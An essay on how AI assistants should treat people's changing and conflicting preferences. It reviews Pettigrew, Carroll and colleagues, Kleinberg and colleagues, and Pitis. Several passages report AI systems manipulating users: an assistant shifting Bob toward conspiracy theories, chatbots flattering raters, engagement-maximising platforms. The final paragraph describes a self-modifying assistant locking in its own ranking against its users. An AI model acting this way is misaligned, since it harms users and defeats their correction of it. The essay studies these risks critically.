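The simplest answer is to do what the person wants now. The present self gives the instructions, and an assistant that overrides them puts its own view of the person's life ahead of theirs. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) gives a counterexample. If Erik pays an extra £50 into his pension this month, he will get a trip to a theme park full of frightening rides when he is ninety. If only his present tastes count, he should pay, because he would love the trip now, even though he probably won't at ninety.

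Pettigrew's Fernando has to make a binding decision about whether his pension scheme will give a tenth of his pension to charity once he retires. He wants to accept the offer, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. His present and future selves would understand each other perfectly well, but they disagree about what matters. So one can't reply, as one could about Erik, that he always wants to enjoy himself and only what he enjoys will change.

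An assistant could instead stay loyal to a person's initial self, and hold people to commitments they asked it to enforce, as Alice asked it to. But Pettigrew's Blandine wanted for years to be a musician and has now completely given up the idea. Friends invite her to join a band on the same day that a university offers her a place to study physics, which she now wants to do. An assistant loyal to her earlier self would choose the band. Unlike Alice, Blandine never asked anyone to hold her to her old ambition, so an assistant could honour explicit commitments without giving every past wish the same weight.

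The later self has a claim too, since it will live with the result and know what it is like. But a choice can seem terrible even if the later self would be glad of it. In Pettigrew's example, Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, there will be no risk. Yet if she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she would not want to have had a different one. Sometimes the later self gives no usable advice. If Cheragh writes her novel, her literary standards will rise and she will wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had.

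Pettigrew's own answer is that people facing such decisions should treat all their selves as a group whose members have different values, and choose by a weighted average of those values. Aneri, for example, is choosing between conservation work and the police. Conservation suits her current values better, but police work would probably change her values, and would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now. Suppose conservation is worth 8 to her, and police work is worth 3 by her current values and 8.5 by the values she would acquire. If her present self has weight w, police work is worth 3w + 8.5(1 − w). This is more than 8 only if w is below 1/11, so she should choose conservation if her present self has any weight above that.

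The calculation assumes that 8 and 8.5 are on the same scale, although selves with different values have no obvious common unit. It also requires a weight, w, and the second half of Pettigrew's book is about how to set such weights. Some ways of discounting future selves leave a person open to money pumps, but Pettigrew argues that this does not make the person irrational.

The remaining candidate is what the person would want on reflection, if they knew the facts and had no biases. Evans and colleagues rely on something like this when their program infers that a smoker would rather quit. It also fits Pettigrew's example of Giang, who values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued it slightly less. Acting on that wish would mean seeking out frivolous company, which his current tastes would lead him to avoid.

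But reflection may not make the selves agree. The young nobleman and the old one could each know all the facts, think carefully and still disagree about the land. In *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit (2006) suggests that decision theory applies only to ordinary, middle-sized decisions. The biggest ones irreversibly change a person's "rationality base", the beliefs and desires they use to decide. As Oxford University Press (2021) explains in a blog post, a person can weigh the costs and benefits of such a choice only from their current outlook, which the choice will change.

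In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit contrasts knowingly making a decision that will change one's preferences with converting and drifting. Someone who drifts makes a series of small choices and notices only afterwards how much they have changed. An assistant seems most likely to change people this way, since its recommendations are small and frequent.

### When the assistant can change the preferences

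Carroll and colleagues have a model of this kind of influence. In the usual model of reinforcement learning, an agent's actions change the state of the world, s, but the reward function stays fixed. In theirs, each action a can also change the person's cognitive state, θ, with probabilities

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

where s′ and θ′ are the next states. The cognitive state covers anything that affects how the person evaluates outcomes, including beliefs and emotions, and each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The assistant influences the person if θ develops differently from how it would have developed had the assistant done nothing.

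In their main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing turns him back. In his normal state, Bob scores a step at 10 if the assistant does nothing and −100 if it shows him a theory. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores the same actions at −100 and 100. If Bob starts in his normal state, ten steps have these totals:

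| Whose preferences score the steps | Assistant never shows theories | Assistant always shows theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his normal state | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 800 |

An assistant that maximises the sum of Bob's satisfaction over all steps, with each step weighted equally, will therefore accept one very bad step to get nine very good ones. This objective rewards the assistant for changing Bob's preferences so that he is easy to please. Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent similarly made its own preferences easy to satisfy.

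An assistant that serves Bob's final self has even more reason to influence him. It would do so with only one step left, because Bob will have changed by the time he scores that step, and will give it 100 instead of 10. An assistant that serves his initial self leaves him alone only if he is in his normal state when it learns his preferences. If he is already a conspiracy theorist by then, it will try to keep him one.

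Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives on this and other examples. Derek, whom they adapt from Parfit, most wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer could nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but would want once she had more energy. For seven of the objectives, the best policy is as follows:

| What the assistant maximises | Bob | Derek | Diana |
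|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each step | Shows him theories | Leaves him alone | Nudges her |
| Approval of the final self | Shows him theories | Encourages poetry until the last step | Nudges her |
| Approval of the initial self | Leaves him alone | Encourages poetry | Leaves her alone |
| Approval of the selves the person would have had without it | Leaves him alone | Encourages poetry | Leaves her alone |
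| Satisfaction at the current step only | Leaves him alone | Encourages poetry | Leaves her alone |
| Satisfaction at each step, with no influence allowed | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |
| Improvement on doing nothing by every self's standard | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |

The assistant whose objective is the final Derek's approval stops encouraging him at the last step, presumably because he then goes back to admiring poets and approves of everything it did. The two most cautious objectives spare both Bob and Derek, but only by doing nothing, which would make a personal trainer useless.

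Bob's and Diana's cases use the same numbers, so no objective calculated from the numbers alone can leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. Someone has to decide that gaining energy is an acceptable way to change and that becoming a conspiracy theorist is not. The eighth objective makes this decision explicit by treating one self's preferences as the correct ones. An assistant that served what the person wants on reflection would do the same.

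A defender of the first objective might argue that Bob is better off believing in conspiracies if the scores are right. Carroll and colleagues answer that this requires the scores of different selves to be comparable, and that each self would have a reason to exaggerate. In his normal state, Bob could score the first theory at −10,000 to protect himself. The conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores, and the contest would never end.

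Shortening the assistant's horizon doesn't reliably help either. With only two steps to go, an assistant that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each step will leave him alone. But a news recommender that looks only one step ahead will show its users clickbait, which it would avoid if it looked further ahead, because clickbait leads users to distrust its recommendations.

Carroll and colleagues match these objectives, with some simplification, to existing systems. Recommenders that learn to maximise total clicks resemble the first. Chatbots that learn from people's ratings resemble the second, because people rate a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

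### Learning and changes of value

This model treats changes of belief and changes of values alike, because θ covers both. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and values. This gives an assistant reason to treat the two kinds of change differently. Suppose Alice asks for fast food because her doctor has told her that the original diagnosis was wrong. She still values her health, and her earlier self would have agreed to the request if she had known about the mistake, so the assistant should order the food. If Alice has stopped caring about her health, her earlier self would not have agreed, and the assistant has to choose between them. If she is only hungry, this is the situation she asked for help with.

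The source of a new belief also matters. In Carroll and colleagues' version of the story, the assistant learns that soothing Alice's worries satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. The assistant may have changed only her beliefs, but if its reassurance was false, her new request is no better informed than her old one.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences cannot be the target for an assistant with a broad range of tasks, because preferences change over time and differ between contexts. They want such an assistant to meet the standards of a good assistant, which everyone with a stake should negotiate. A good human assistant might remind Alice of her earlier request, ask what has changed and then do as she says. This seems sensible for fast food. The right standard is less clear for the nobleman's estates, and whoever writes it will have to say when a person's earlier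 instruction should override a later one.

### Engagement and the divided user

A person can also have conflicting preferences at the same moment. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare online platforms to a party host who keeps refilling a bowl of potato chips because a guest keeps eating them, though the guest may be hoping the host will take the bowl away.

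In their model, a user looks at a series of items, such as videos, and has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. After each item there is a probability p that the impulsive side wants another, in which case the user carries on automatically. Otherwise the thoughtful side decides. It stays interested after each item with probability q. While it is interested, an item is worth v on average, and every item costs W in time the user could have spent elsewhere. The user's expected utility S and session length T are

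S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items the user wanted to see, and the second covers the extra ones they watched on impulse after losing interest. If S would be negative, the user stays away altogether. With v = 2 and W = 1, different kinds of content give these results:

| Content | p | q | Items per session | User's utility |
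|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.95 | 20 | 20 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 6 |
| As hard to stop as the user will tolerate | 0.909 | 0.9 | 20 | 0 |

Two of these kinds of content produce sessions of 20 items, but one gives the user a utility of 20 and the other gives none. A platform that measures only session length cannot tell them apart. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can vary only p, the value that maximises session length leaves the user with zero utility. Each change seems to work until p rises past that value and the user quits.

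The platform in this model tries to make its users happy and assumes that people who stay longer are happier. Content that appeals to impulse isn't always bad. If harder-to-stop content is also more valuable, the user's utility can rise with p at first and then fall.

The model assumes that users correctly predict how much they will get from a visit, so they can protect themselves by staying away. Users who underestimated p would keep visiting even though the visits left them worse off, and a platform that maximised session length could push p higher. The model also counts only the thoughtful side's utility, which reasonably assumes that this is the self that matters.

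### Consistent people, inconsistent groups

An assistant may also have to serve several people at once, such as a household. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, imagine a couple, Constantine and Patience, who discount exponentially with γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.8 and decide by adding up their utilities. Suppose they can each have 10 today or 15 tomorrow. The totals are 10 + 10 = 20 and 15(0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10. If both dates are a day further off, the totals are 10(0.5 + 0.8) = 13 and 15(0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35, so they plan to wait, but when the day comes they will take the 10.

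Neither Constantine nor Patience has changed their mind. Constantine's discounted utility shrinks faster than Patience's, so the further ahead the couple look, the more their total depends on Patience's. If a large group's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group discounts hyperbolically, for the same reason that Fedus and colleagues' program does.

The published version, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), proves that when people share a stream of consumption but discount it at different rates, any method of combining their utilities that respects unanimous preferences is time-inconsistent unless it follows one member alone. Voting can instead lead to cycles, in which the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Jackson and Yariv also ran experiments in which one person chose for others who had different discount rates. Three quarters of the choosers showed present bias,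 and fewer than 2% were consistent.

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that this result assumes the group evaluates the future in the same way on every date. A group that adds up its members' utilities can be consistent if each member's weight shrinks at that member's own discount rate. After a day, Constantine's weight is 0.5 and Patience's is 0.8, so the couple compare 13 with 13.35, just as they did the day before, and they wait. But after ten days, Constantine has less than a hundredth of Patience's weight.

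Millner and Heal defend shifting weights with the example of Ada and Bertha, twins who inherit a fortune at sixty. A planner gives each of them half. Ten years later Ada, who is impatient, has spent much more of her share than Bertha has. A planner who still weighed them equally would presumably want to take some of Bertha's money and give it to Ada, while one with shifting weights would leave the original division alone. Shifting weights seem fair when each person has a separate share, but less fair to Constantine, who has to live with joint decisions that give his preferences less and less weight.

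*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) presents a result that matters for designing AI systems and applies to one person's competing aims as well as to groups. Suppose an agent can work or play each day. Play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor (γ) of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3, with a γ of 0.9. Working forever is worth 3.00, playing once and then working forever 3.20, and playing forever 1.00. The agent therefore plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. The next day it makes the same calculation and plays again, so it ends up playing forever.

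Pitis proves that if aims have different discount factors, no reward function that depends only on the current situation and action can combine them consistently in every case. The reward also has to depend on what has already happened. Pitis's remedy uses the same shifting weights as Millner and Heal's, and the program has to store only one extra number for each aim. On the second day, these weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working forever is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent works.

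This makes the agent resolute, but it brings back the problem of serving the initial self, because the first day's preferences decide everything that follows. Pitis proposes a compromise called historical discounting, in which the agent mixes its accumulated weights, in proportion η, with fresh ones, in proportion 1 − η, at each step. Choosing η still means deciding how much earlier selves should count. In one example, the agent gradually comes to value playing once every ten steps. With η = 1, it plays once and then works forever, ignoring the change. With η = 0, it plays for five steps before settling into the new pattern. With η = 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step, which is worth 3.105 by the first day's standard, close to the maximum of 3.2.

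Developers who give an assistant fixed weights for users with different discount rates will therefore build a time-inconsistent agent, even if every user is consistent. If the assistant is sophisticated and can modify itself, it will have the same reason as Miller and Yampolskiy's agent to lock in its current ranking. For the evenly spread group, switching to shifting weights would give the assistant the same rewritten discount function as that agent. The assistant would then keep to its original plan even when its users, weighted equally, had come to favour another.
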